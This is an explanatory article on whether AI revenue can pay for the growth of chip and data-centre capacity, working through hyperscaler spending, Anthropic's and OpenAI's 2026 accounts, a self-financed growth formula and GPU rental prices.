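# Can AI revenue pay for the expansion of chip and data-centre capacity?

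## What would it mean for the AI build-out to pay for itself?

Companies that train and sell large AI models need specialised chips, housed in data centres with a large supply of electric power. Much of this computing capacity belongs to the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and internet companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026), an investor's map of the sector's money flows, reports that the hyperscalers' capital spending rose from about $235 billion in 2024 to $431 billion in 2025, and that they planned to spend about $775 billion in 2026.

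The AI build-out would pay for itself if cash from selling AI services covered the cost of the new capacity, without money from lenders or new shareholders. Companies would use that cash to buy chips, run more services on them, and buy more chips with the proceeds. Whether this is happening is at least four separate questions, though people usually ask it as one. The same accounts can support a yes to one and a no to another, partly because of the path a customer's money takes.

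### The path of one dollar

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 ahead of a stock-market listing. In the third quarter it had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. That is 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents a quarter earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Staff cost another 10 cents, more than half of it in shares. Total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an official operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Excluding share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, neither of which used cash, Anthropic kept 15 cents of each dollar.

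Anthropic has so far put very little into capacity of its own, because it mostly rents. But part of the 58 cents resembles investment. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on research and development, including work on models that Anthropic had yet to sell. The company could in principle cut that spending and show a large profit, though probably not for long, since its customers can switch to a rival's newer model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also pays cloud providers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, estimates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a part-owner.

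The cloud company that receives the 58 cents has small running costs and expensive equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), examines a single rack of 72 Nvidia processors. Installing it costs about $4.5 million, including its share of land, buildings, power equipment and cooling. The large clouds quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, while electricity, maintenance and similar costs come to about $0.2 million. The study concludes that a fully used rack earns back its cost in about a year. This is a favourable case, because it uses quoted prices and a customer of Anthropic's size presumably negotiates lower ones. Still, only two or three cents of each dollar of rent go on running the machine, which leaves the rest for the cloud company to keep or spend on more racks.

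Suppose it spends 56 of its 58 cents on new capacity. About two thirds of that, 37 cents, buys server racks, according to the Bank of Italy figures. Nvidia is the leading designer of accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, and Newton puts its operating margin at 60%. If Nvidia received the whole price of the racks, it would keep about 22 cents as operating profit. This overstates Nvidia's profit, since firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble the servers. Other companies manufacture Nvidia's chips, so its profit adds to manufacturing capacity only if Nvidia passes it on. Nvidia invests some of the profit in its own customers.

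At most 15 cents remain for the manufacturers. TSMC, in Taiwan, is a foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Newton puts the three companies' operating margins at 54%, 53% and 66%, so even if they received the full 15 cents, they would keep only 8 to 10 as operating profit. Profit can fund new capacity most directly at these companies. A factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and its owner has to fill it with machines from toolmakers such as ASML and Applied Materials. The toolmakers are paid last, from what the foundries and memory makers decide to spend on expansion. They use that revenue to buy parts and enlarge their own plants, and keep the rest.

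These amounts in cents are approximate because the margins cover each company's whole business, but the overall pattern is more reliable. Even if the cloud company reinvests nearly everything it receives, about 30 cents of the customer's dollar become profit for the chip designer and the manufacturers, whose managers decide whether to build factories, pay dividends or hold the money as cash.

### How a profitable company runs out of cash

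Profit is a poor guide to whether a company can pay for its own growth. This is easier to see in an invented example than in real accounts.

Fenwick Compute owns racks of accelerators and rents them out. Its founders paid for the first $100 million of racks and left $50 million in the bank. Every $100 million of racks brings in $60 million of rent a year and costs $20 million to run. The $40 million difference is **operating cash flow**, the cash a business generates before any investment. Demand is strong, so late each year Fenwick buys enough racks to enlarge its stock by 70% for the next year. Cash spent on long-lived assets like these is **capital expenditure**, or capex. Operating cash flow minus capex is **free cash flow**.

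Accountants expect a rack to last five years, so they charge a fifth of its price against profit in each year of service, rather than the full price on the day Fenwick pays for it. That yearly charge is called **depreciation**. This example excludes tax.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in service, at cost | 100 | 170 |
| Rent received | 60 | 102 |
| Running costs | 20 | 34 |
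| Operating cash flow | 40 | 68 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 34 |
| Reported profit | 20 | 34 |
| Capex | 70 | 119 |
| Free cash flow | −30 | −51 |
| Cash at year end | 20 | −31 |

In the second year, Fenwick's profit grows by 70%, but it cannot pay its bills, even though its accounts are honest. The charge for racks reduces that year's profit by $34 million, while buying racks takes $119 million in cash. To complete the purchase, Fenwick must raise $31 million of **outside capital** by borrowing, selling new shares, or finding a lessor to buy the racks and rent them to it. It could instead grow more slowly. Capex of $40 million in the first year would have increased its stock of racks by 40% without outside capital. How fast a company can grow this way depends on how much cash a dollar of racks earns, how soon, and for how many years. If Fenwick had bought no racks in the first year, its bank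 balance would have risen by $40 million, twice its reported profit.

The five-year life is a guess, and profit depends on it. If newer chips make the racks worthless after three years, first-year depreciation should be $33 million and profit less than $7 million, though the cash in the table stays the same. Fenwick's cash suffers later, when it has to replace the racks two years early. Carpinelli and colleagues think quick payback answers much of the worry about short-lived hardware, since a rack that has already earned back its price can be scrapped early without a loss. They are more worried about free cash flow, which frequent replacement reduces for as long as the company wants to keep its capacity.

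Amazon's accounts in early 2026 followed the same pattern as Fenwick's. Over twelve months, its operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion, but its free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon remained profitable throughout.

Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but its free cash flow was positive. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, finds operating cash flow of $3.93 billion and capex of $482 million, which leaves free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Nearly all of the loss came from convertible notes, a kind of loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes had risen in value, which counts as a loss for Anthropic but costs it no cash.

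Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company set up to buy racks of TPUs, Google's accelerators, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The money to buy these chips therefore comes from lenders rather than from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic pays over the life of the lease, so the purchase never enters its capex, and the borrowing doesn't appear in the accounts that most people read.

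A company raises outside capital from a share sale only when the shares are new. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offers 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Existing holders offer another 24 million, and Anthropic receives nothing from those.

### Four versions of the question

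The first question is whether a single AI developer covers the cost of its own compute. Anthropic did so in the first nine months of 2026, at least in the narrow sense. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, gives operating cash flow of $6.6 billion after paying for compute. But Anthropic mostly rented that compute, so its cash flow does not show that the owners of the chips and data centres could build them without borrowing.

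One test of whether the build-out pays for itself is whether a hyperscaler can fund its data centres from all its businesses together. For years hyperscalers clearly could, but their capex is now close to their operating cash flow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, fitted trends to the accounts of the five largest hyperscalers from 2023 to early 2026 and found capex growing about 70% a year, against 23% for operating cash flow. On those trends, capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. A company can pass this test and still borrow, because it has other uses for its cash, such as buying back its own shares. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the five companies issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, about a third of their capex, and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, while cutting back on buybacks.

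The hyperscaler's test counts money from businesses other than AI. Alphabet, for example, earns large profits from advertising and spends much of the cash on data centres. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, because one line of business pays for another. The advertising profit is inside money for Alphabet, which earned it and doesn't rely on a lender to renew it, but it is outside money for AI as an activity, because the advertisers were paying for advertisements. Suppose a company earns $100 from advertising and $20 from AI, after running costs, and spends $90 on AI data centres. The company has funded itself with $30 to spare, but its AI business is $70 short.

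A stricter test is whether AI revenue alone can fund AI capacity. This means treating the whole sector as a single business, counting only what final customers pay for AI and ignoring what AI companies pay each other. Newton draws a similar line between "exogenous" money, which enters the AI economy from elsewhere, and "endogenous" money, which only moves between its layers. He counts both customers' payments and advertising profit as exogenous, which is reasonable for a map of flows, but a test of self-funding has to separate them because only customers' payments are AI revenue. Newton estimates those payments at $116 billion to $140 billion a year in mid-2026, before any costs, compared with planned capex of $775 billion. Some of his revenue figures were months old in a market growing very fast, and part of the capex serves older cloud work, but neither correction looks large enough to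 close the gap in 2026.

A harder problem with this version is that nobody outside the companies can accurately separate AI from the rest of the business, because the hyperscalers do not publish separate accounts for it. Meta's data centres mainly run Meta's own applications, so if better models increase advertising sales there, part of Meta's reported advertising revenue is a return on AI. An estimate that counts only subscriptions and usage fees leaves out that return.

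The last version of the question is whether chip suppliers can pay for new factories out of their own profits. With operating margins above 50%, several of them probably can. But that is limited evidence that AI is paying for itself, because a chip bought with borrowed money brings its maker the same cash as one bought with subscription fees. Suppliers also count the hyperscalers' 2026 capex as revenue at once, while the hyperscalers spread it over five years or more of depreciation. Suppliers can therefore fund themselves entirely during a boom financed by lenders, until the buyers cut their orders. SK Hynix went through a mild version of such a downturn between 2022 and 2023, when its revenue fell about 27% and its operating margin went from 16% to minus 24%.

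### Why the answer matters

More computing power has driven much of the recent progress in AI, and keeping up the pace requires exponentially growing spending. If the industry funded itself only from its own earnings, it could expand only as fast as those earnings and the supply of chips and power allowed. With outside capital, it can expand much faster than its earnings alone would allow, for as long as investors and lenders are willing to fund it.

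That gives the outsiders influence over the build-out. Lenders can charge more or refuse, and hyperscalers' shareholders can object to losing their buybacks. Suppliers can also withhold support. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU racks, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion if Anthropic stops paying, but it could refuse to do the same for the next deal. If AI paid for itself, these groups would have much less power to slow expansion, and the decision would rest with customers, the companies' own managers, governments and the owners of scarce factories. So far the lenders have been willing. Epoch AI counts nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and infers that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. These figures are also evidence that this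 programme, at least, did not pay for itself at the start.

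## How fast can capacity grow on its own cash?

Fenwick Compute could have paid for growth of 40% from its first year's cash, but not 70%. A short formula combines the four quantities that determine this limit for any owner of computing capacity. It works equally well for a firm with a few racks and for the whole sector treated as one business.

### The formula

Let K be the amount, in dollars, that the capacity in service cost to build. Each dollar of K earns y dollars of cash a year after running costs, where y is the **cash yield**. Fenwick's was 0.4, because $100 million of racks earned $40 million. The owner uses a share s of the cash for new capacity and the rest for other purposes, such as research, tax or dividends. The owner therefore spends s·y·K dollars a year on new capacity.

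Capacity also wears out, at a rate δ (delta). A δ of 0.2 means that losses run at a fifth of the capacity in service per year. This rate includes both broken machines and the decline in what ageing machines can earn.

The last quantity is the **delivery lag** L, the years between paying for capacity and its first revenue. Capacity that starts work today comes from money the owner spent L years ago, when there was less capacity and so less cash. Putting these together:

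yearly change in K = s·y·(K as it was L years ago) − δ·(K today)

Now suppose that K grows steadily at a rate g. The capacity of L years ago was then e^(−gL) times today's, where e is the constant 2.718 that describes continuous compounding. Substituting this and dividing both sides by today's K gives the self-financed growth rate:

**g = s·y·e^(−gL) − δ**

Here g is a continuous rate, so capacity grows by e^g − 1 a year. A g of 0.3 means 35% growth a year rather than 30%, because racks added in January earn cash that buys more racks before December.

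If the yield is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and the owner reinvests everything (s = 1), then with no lag g is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which compounds to 35% a year. With a one-year lag, g appears on both sides of the equation and is easiest to find by trial. It is about 0.207, since 0.5 × e^(−0.207) − 0.2 ≈ 0.207. Capacity then grows 23% a year. A two-year lag reduces growth to 18%.

The share of cash reinvested affects growth even more than the lag does. If the owner with the one-year lag kept half the cash for other uses, growth would fall from 23% to about 4%, because replacing worn-out machines would use most of the other half.

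The formula can also be solved for the yield that a chosen growth rate requires. Growth of 70% a year is a natural target because the hyperscalers' capex has recently grown at about that pace. An owner with $100 billion of capacity today and a one-year lag would need $170 billion of capacity a year from now. It would then have to be adding $90 billion a year to keep growing and $34 billion a year to replace losses. The cash from today's $100 billion has to pay for all $124 billion, so the yield must be about 1.24, which means capacity must earn back its cost in under ten months. The required yield would be 0.73 with no lag and 2.1 with a two-year lag.

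In 1977 the finance professor Robert Higgins published a related formula, the **sustainable growth rate**, which is the share of profit a company retains multiplied by its profit per dollar of shareholders' money. If there is no lag and depreciation matches δ, then y − δ is profit per dollar of capacity, and the two formulas agree for a company that has no debt and retains all its profit. But Higgins also allowed a company to borrow more as its shareholders' stake grew, keeping the ratio of debt to equity constant. If the owner in the first example, with no lag, borrows a dollar at 7% interest for every dollar of its own, each of its own dollars earns 30 cents directly and another 23 cents from the borrowed dollar, after interest. Growth rises from 35% to 70% a year. This is sustainable by Higgins's definition, but it depends on lenders supplying half of the money.

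### A one-gigawatt data centre

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The gigawatt is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch's assumptions about power use and prices imply that about $0.6 billion of the annual running cost is electricity. If the price of electricity doubled, the yield would fall by less than 0.02.

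The estimate is stylised and assumes a site owned by an American hyperscaler and filled with Nvidia's GB200 racks of 72 processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a somewhat higher typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. It also gives a cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, so quoted costs can differ by almost half depending on which power is measured.

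Rent depends on the number of processors. An installed rack costs $4.5 million in the Bank of Italy study, so $38 billion pays for about 8,400 racks, or roughly 600,000 processors. That works out to just under 120 kilowatts a rack, close to what these racks are built to draw. If customers rent every processor every hour of the year, each dollar of the hourly price per processor brings in about $5.3 billion a year.

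The hourly price is harder to establish. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median posted price of $7.99 in November 2026 for the B200, which belongs to the same generation as the GB200. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the GB200 itself at $6.22. Customers who reserve seem to pay much less. Sarı's median for the newer B300 is $9.32 on demand and $5.02 reserved, though the two figures come from different groups of providers. But some very large customers pay more. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX recently cut its price for small clusters of the GB200's generation to $10 to $12, about what Anthropic and Google already pay it. Live in the Future calculates that an earlier Anthropic contract works out at $7.78 across a mixture of older and newer chips. Posted prices for the same chip also vary widely. Sarı found the H200 at prices from $2.09 to $13.78.

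Because of this spread, a range of rents is more useful than a single rent. The growth rates below assume full reinvestment and δ = 0.2.

| Rent per processor-hour | Cash after running costs, $ billion a year | Cash yield | Growth with one-year lag | Growth with two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 20.1 | 0.53 | 25% | 19% |
| $6 | 30.6 | 0.81 | 44% | 31% |
| $8 | 41.1 | 1.08 | 61% | 41% |
| $10 | 51.7 | 1.36 | 77% | 50% |

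These numbers are high. At a rent of $6 an hour, which looks like a cautious figure for late 2026, the owner could expand its capacity by 44% a year with no outside money. Growth of 70% would require a rent of about $9.15. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, offers a rough check. It puts the market rent of a B200 at $8.92 an hour and reports that cloud companies recover the cost of their chips in about nine months. At that rent, the whole data centre, including buildings, would pay for itself in about ten months.

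But rents overstate the yield of AI. Some tenants pay partly with investors' money, so high rents do not mean that final customers pay enough to support the sector's growth. Idle hours also reduce the yield, since an owner who rents out 80% of the available hours at $10 earns the same revenue as one who rents out all of them at $8.

A data centre can be a good investment at rents that would pay for hardly any growth. Epoch AI also works out a full yearly cost, in which the price of the equipment is spread over its life as an annual charge that includes a return. This comes to $8.5 billion a year, or about $1.60 per processor-hour. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, it would be about $13 billion, or $2.50 an hour. In the growth formula, $1.60 also happens to be the rent at which the yield equals δ and capacity stands still. At rents between $1.60 and $9.15, the data centre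 is profitable but cannot pay for 70% growth.

### Two assumptions that are too harsh

In the formula, the owner pays for everything on the day of the order, but builders and suppliers usually take money in stages. If payments are spread evenly over a one-year lag, the average dollar is tied up for only six months before the capacity starts earning. Growth in the first example then rises from 23% to 27%, and the yield needed for 70% growth falls from 1.24 to 0.96. In a downturn, however, an owner paying in stages may run short of cash with a half-finished building that earns nothing.

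The other problem is wear, because a constant δ means that a new rack starts to lose value at once, at the same rate as an old one. If every rack instead earns full rent for exactly five years and then nothing, a fast-growing owner retires few racks in any year because most of them are new. Fenwick, for instance, had nothing to replace in its first year. With five-year racks, the first example grows 33% a year rather than 23%, and 70% growth needs a yield of 0.97 even if the owner pays in full at the start.

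Posted rents give mixed evidence about which picture of wear is better. Sarı finds that the median rent of chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, or about 22% a year, which is close to a δ of 0.2. Over the same period, the median rent of chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 because demand outpaced supply. These trends are rough, because the set of providers changes from month to month. They suggest that wear was unusually slow for recent chips, which helped their owners grow, though it may not stay slow. Buildings and power equipment also outlast several generations of chips, which lowers the average δ a little further.

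If both corrections apply in full, 70% growth with a one-year lag requires a yield of only 0.75, or a rent of about $5.60. If a fifth of the hours go unsold, the required rent rises to $7. Rents in late 2026 were around this level, so an owner of racks might just have managed 70% growth from its own cash if it reinvested everything and could get delivery within a year. The required rent depends so much on the assumptions that about $9 and about $6 are both defensible estimates.

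Assuming delivery within a year is optimistic for some kinds of capacity. A supplier can ship finished racks to an existing building in months, but new power connections and chip factories take years.

### When extra capacity earns less

So far we have assumed that rent stays the same however much capacity owners add. This is reasonable for one small firm, but if every owner grew at 60% a year, they would probably have to cut rents to find customers for all the new racks.

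A common way to describe this is to write yearly revenue as

R = A·K^β

The exponent β (beta) is the percentage by which revenue rises when capacity rises by 1%. Doubling capacity raises revenue by 41% if β is 0.5 and by 74% if β is 0.8. The factor A stands for demand at a given capacity, and it rises when customers will pay more in total for the same amount of computing.

If A grows at a rate g_A and capacity at g, revenue grows at g_A + β·g. Suppose that capacity grows faster than revenue. Each dollar of capacity then earns less, the owner has less cash to reinvest, and growth slows. If capacity grows more slowly than revenue, the yield rises and growth picks up. The two settle down when they grow at the same rate, which means g = g_A + β·g, or

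**g = g_A / (1 − β)**

With g_A at 0.2 and β at 0.5, long-run growth is 0.4, or 49% a year. If β is 0.8, it is 1.0, or 172% a year. For long-run growth of 70% a year, demand at given capacity must rise about 30% a year if β is 0.5, but only 11% if β is 0.8. The results therefore depend heavily on β, which is hard to measure because revenue, capacity and model quality have all risen together, making it difficult to tell how much of the revenue came from capacity and how much from quality.

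If A doesn't grow, capacity eventually stops growing too. Suppose rent starts at $8 and β is 0.5. By the time capacity has quadrupled, rent has fallen to $4 and self-financed growth with a one-year lag has dropped from 61% to 25%. Growth stops when capacity reaches about 24 times its starting size, where rent is $1.60.

The long-run growth rate does not depend on the reinvested share, the lag or the rate of wear, but these still determine the yield at which growth settles. Capacity that grows at a g of 0.4 needs a yield of about 0.9 if the lag is one year and 1.3 if it is two, so slower delivery would leave capacity scarcer and rents higher without reducing long-run growth. The economist Robert Solow's 1956 model gives a similar result for whole economies, in which a country that saves more becomes richer but its long-run growth rate depends on technology and population. Without the lag,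 the fixed-yield formula is close to the older Harrod–Domar model, in which more saving permanently raises growth.

For AI, the Solow version implies that outside capital can get capacity built sooner but cannot keep it growing faster than demand allows. With g_A at 0.2, β at 0.5, δ at 0.2 and no lag, it takes a little over two years to close half of any gap between the actual yield and its long-run level, so outside capital can still make a large difference to capacity over the next few years.

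If β is 1 or more, growth could become faster and faster. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) studies an equation of the same family, in which capital grows by r·K^ζ minus wear and the cost of deploying AI. Here r is a reinvestment rate, and ζ (zeta) has the role of β. The paper shows that capital can become infinite in a finite time only if ζ is greater than 1 and capital has already passed a critical level. Its equation for capital has no delivery lag. Adding a fixed lag of L years rules out infinite capital in a finite time, because today's deliveries can't exceed what a finite stock of capital paid for L years ago.

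Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break a similar exponent into parts. In their model, more training compute makes AI more capable, greater capability raises revenue, and revenue buys more compute. The strength of this loop is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more compute, multiplied by the percentage gain in revenue from 1% more capability. The loop accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. If it is below 1, acceleration requires another source of improvement, such as better data or AI systems that improve AI, which would appear as growth in A in the simpler formula. Like Solow, Cunningham and colleagues assume that investment rises in proportion to output, so s is constant. Their calibration leaves out loops through the wider economy, which they think will be slower than the loop in which AI speeds up research.

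### What price cuts and better models do

The value of β depends on how customers respond to prices. If a 1% price cut sells n% more computing, the seller must cut the price by (1/n)% to sell 1% more, so revenue rises by (1 − 1/n)%. β is therefore 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 if n is 2 and 0.8 if n is 5. If n is below 1, extra capacity reduces revenue.

A price cut made to fill new racks is therefore already part of β. But if two AI developers undercut each other in a price war when customers would have bought nearly as much anyway, they collect less from the same capacity, and A falls. Efficiency gains raise A. If new software lets a chip produce twice as many tokens (the word fragments AI developers bill for), revenue changes as it would if capacity doubled without anyone paying for it. With β at 0.5, A rises by 41%, even though the price of a token falls.

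Better models mostly raise A, because customers will pay more for an hour of computing that does more useful work. They may also raise β by opening up new uses, so that not all the extra capacity goes to customers who already have nearly enough. But one developer's better model can lower its rival's A.

Prices in 2026 show several of these effects at once. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged during the year while the rent of processors rose. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage surged, but spending growth slowed sharply, and an economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. Phillips argues that usage doesn't pay for data centres, in reply to optimists who cite the Jevons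 paradox, that using a resource more efficiently may increase its total use. His argument is consistent with the formula, in which any β below 1 lets usage grow faster than revenue. But spending was still growing, and the slowdown could come from a weaker g_A as easily as from a low β.

Phillips also concludes that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge, by a growing margin. Rents and token prices alone don't establish this, because the result also depends on how many tokens each processor-hour produces. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A developer facing both changes would earn as much per dollar of rent as before if each processor-hour produced about 2.9 times as many tokens. Better software and smaller models can together produce gains that large, but three months is a short time to achieve them.

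To rack owners, rising rents meant that demand was outrunning capacity, but by late November this was less clear. Parekh cites an index of actual rental deals in which B300 rents were 24% below their mid-October level and B200 rents about 9% below their early November level. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants at about $5 an hour, against a market rate of $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. A few days later, CFi.CN more calmly attributed the fall to a one-off change in regulation and pointed out that the B200 still cost far more than the $6.38 of three months earlier. A few weeks of lower rents are not enough to estimate β, but they are a reason not to project the growth rates at $8 or $10 very far ahead.

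### Dollars and computing power

All the growth rates above are in dollars. Computing power can grow faster because a dollar buys more of it each year. If dollars of capacity grow 35% a year and each new dollar buys an illustrative 30% more computing power than a year earlier, computing power grows about 75% a year in the long run.

Performance per chip is an unreliable guide to performance per dollar, which rises more slowly because newer chips usually cost more. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an Epoch AI analysis of 500 large AI systems, whose performance doubled every nine months. The number of chips in a system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, which together make about 2.6-fold.

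Cheaper computing also lowers the rent that last year's chips earn, because a rival with newer machines can charge less for the same work. Suppose δ is 0.2, of which 0.05 is breakage and 0.15 is falling rent caused by better chips. With a yield of 0.5 and no lag, the dollar value of capacity grows 35% a year. Computing power grows 57%, because the old machines still do the same work, although they earn less for it. If chips improved faster and rents fell to match, computing power would still grow 57% a year, while growth in dollars would slow. Owners gain extra computing growth from cheaper chips only when rents fall more slowly than the cost of computing. This was the case in the autumn of 2026, when demand was strong enough to push rents up.

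## Do AI developers earn enough to pay for their compute?

A rack owner can count on high rents only while its tenants can pay them. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the largest tenants. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered its compute and other cash costs, with some money left over. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, with accounts to the end of June, and added the third quarter in an amendment a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment in detail. The table below combines those figures with the second-quarter compute bill from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The first quarter is the half-year total minus the second quarter, and the columns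 do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| $ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.43 | $2.06 | $1.71 |

Anthropic told investors that it is trying to raise the ratio in the last row. The ratio rose sharply in the spring, when revenue grew 144% in a quarter, and fell in the summer, when revenue grew 47%. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending rose by $4.3 billion.

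Anthropic attributes the swing from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for its donation-matching programme. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's cash flow was steadier than its earnings. Sacra puts its operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.6 billion, of which about $2.7 billion came in during the loss-making third quarter. That is close to its adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charge.

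Anthropic has also kept nearly all the money that investors gave it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of outside money in its whole history of training and selling models. Nolan puts its liquidity at the end of September at $146.6 billion, but this includes a credit line, and Anthropic would have to repay anything it borrowed. Anthropic has since raised more money by selling shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

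### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about forty times its operating loss. As in the first half, nearly all of the loss ($21.9 billion) came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar promises of future shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

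Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion borrows $100 million, and the lender may later take shares at the $1 billion valuation instead of repayment. If the company's value then triples, the lender can claim shares worth about $300 million, so the accounts show a debt of $300 million and a loss of $200 million. The company pays no cash when it records this loss, and none when the lender takes the shares and the debt disappears.

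The loss is partly real, because the start-up's other shareholders gave up shares for $100 million when they could later have sold them for $300 million. But it doesn't reduce what the company can spend on compute and, oddly, it is largest when the business is doing best. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's notes effectively converted already. If so, losses of this kind should soon stop.

### Why short-term compute costs more

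The $5.0 billion of short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill. Anthropic says that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. It doesn't say how much more, but a fairly small premium would explain the results. If short-term compute cost 13% more, buying the same amount at multi-year contract prices would have saved about $570 million, the entire operating loss. A premium of 18% would account for the fall in Anthropic's adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15%.

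The true premium may well be larger. A cloud company with a five-year contract knows it will recover the cost of its racks, and it can borrow against the contract to buy them. If it rents the same racks for three months, they may sit idle in the fourth, so it charges more to cover that risk. Long contracts also fix the price at signing, so Anthropic avoided part of the later rise in rents on the capacity it had already booked. For the rest, it had to pay the market price that summer, when capacity was scarce.

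Some long contracts may in practice be short-term. Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX runs for three years at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investor site inter.capital. At the full rate, the contract would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, which could be a large part of the $5.0 billion, though that is a guess.

Anthropic is setting up Anthropic Direct to replace short-term compute. Partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the equipment for five years. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over the leases, excluding interest. This should be cheaper than short-term compute as long as market rents stay high. If they fall, Anthropic would pay above the market price and could not leave after 90 days.

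### OpenAI's three loss figures

OpenAI is still private, so its public figures come from journalists who have seen its documents or spoken to its investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Because revenue grew faster than the loss, the adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%.

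Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a loss of $13.5 billion for the same quarter. This is larger than the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion because the adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. A fair comparison with Anthropic therefore uses either adjusted results, a loss of $10.9 billion against a profit of $2.5 billion, or full operating results, a loss of $13.5 billion against a loss of $0.6 billion.

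OpenAI's **cash burn** is the amount by which its cash falls before it raises new money. It differs from both figures above because it includes equipment purchases, whereas an operating loss includes depreciation, and because it depends on when bills fall due. OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 is about $45 billion, or $11 billion a quarter, which is close to the adjusted loss. If its fourth-quarter revenue is $12.5 billion, its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion, and it will burn roughly $1.30 for each dollar of revenue, on top of spending that dollar.

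Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales that cloud partners make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison but does not affect its profit, because Anthropic also counts the partners' share as a cost.

How much each company spent to grow is a better sign of where it is heading. From the second quarter to the third, OpenAI added $3.3 billion of revenue and $4.1 billion of costs, excluding share-based pay, or about $1.24 of new cost for each new dollar of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted costs rose by about 95 cents for each new dollar of revenue. At that rate, its profit would keep growing in dollars but shrink towards 5% of revenue.

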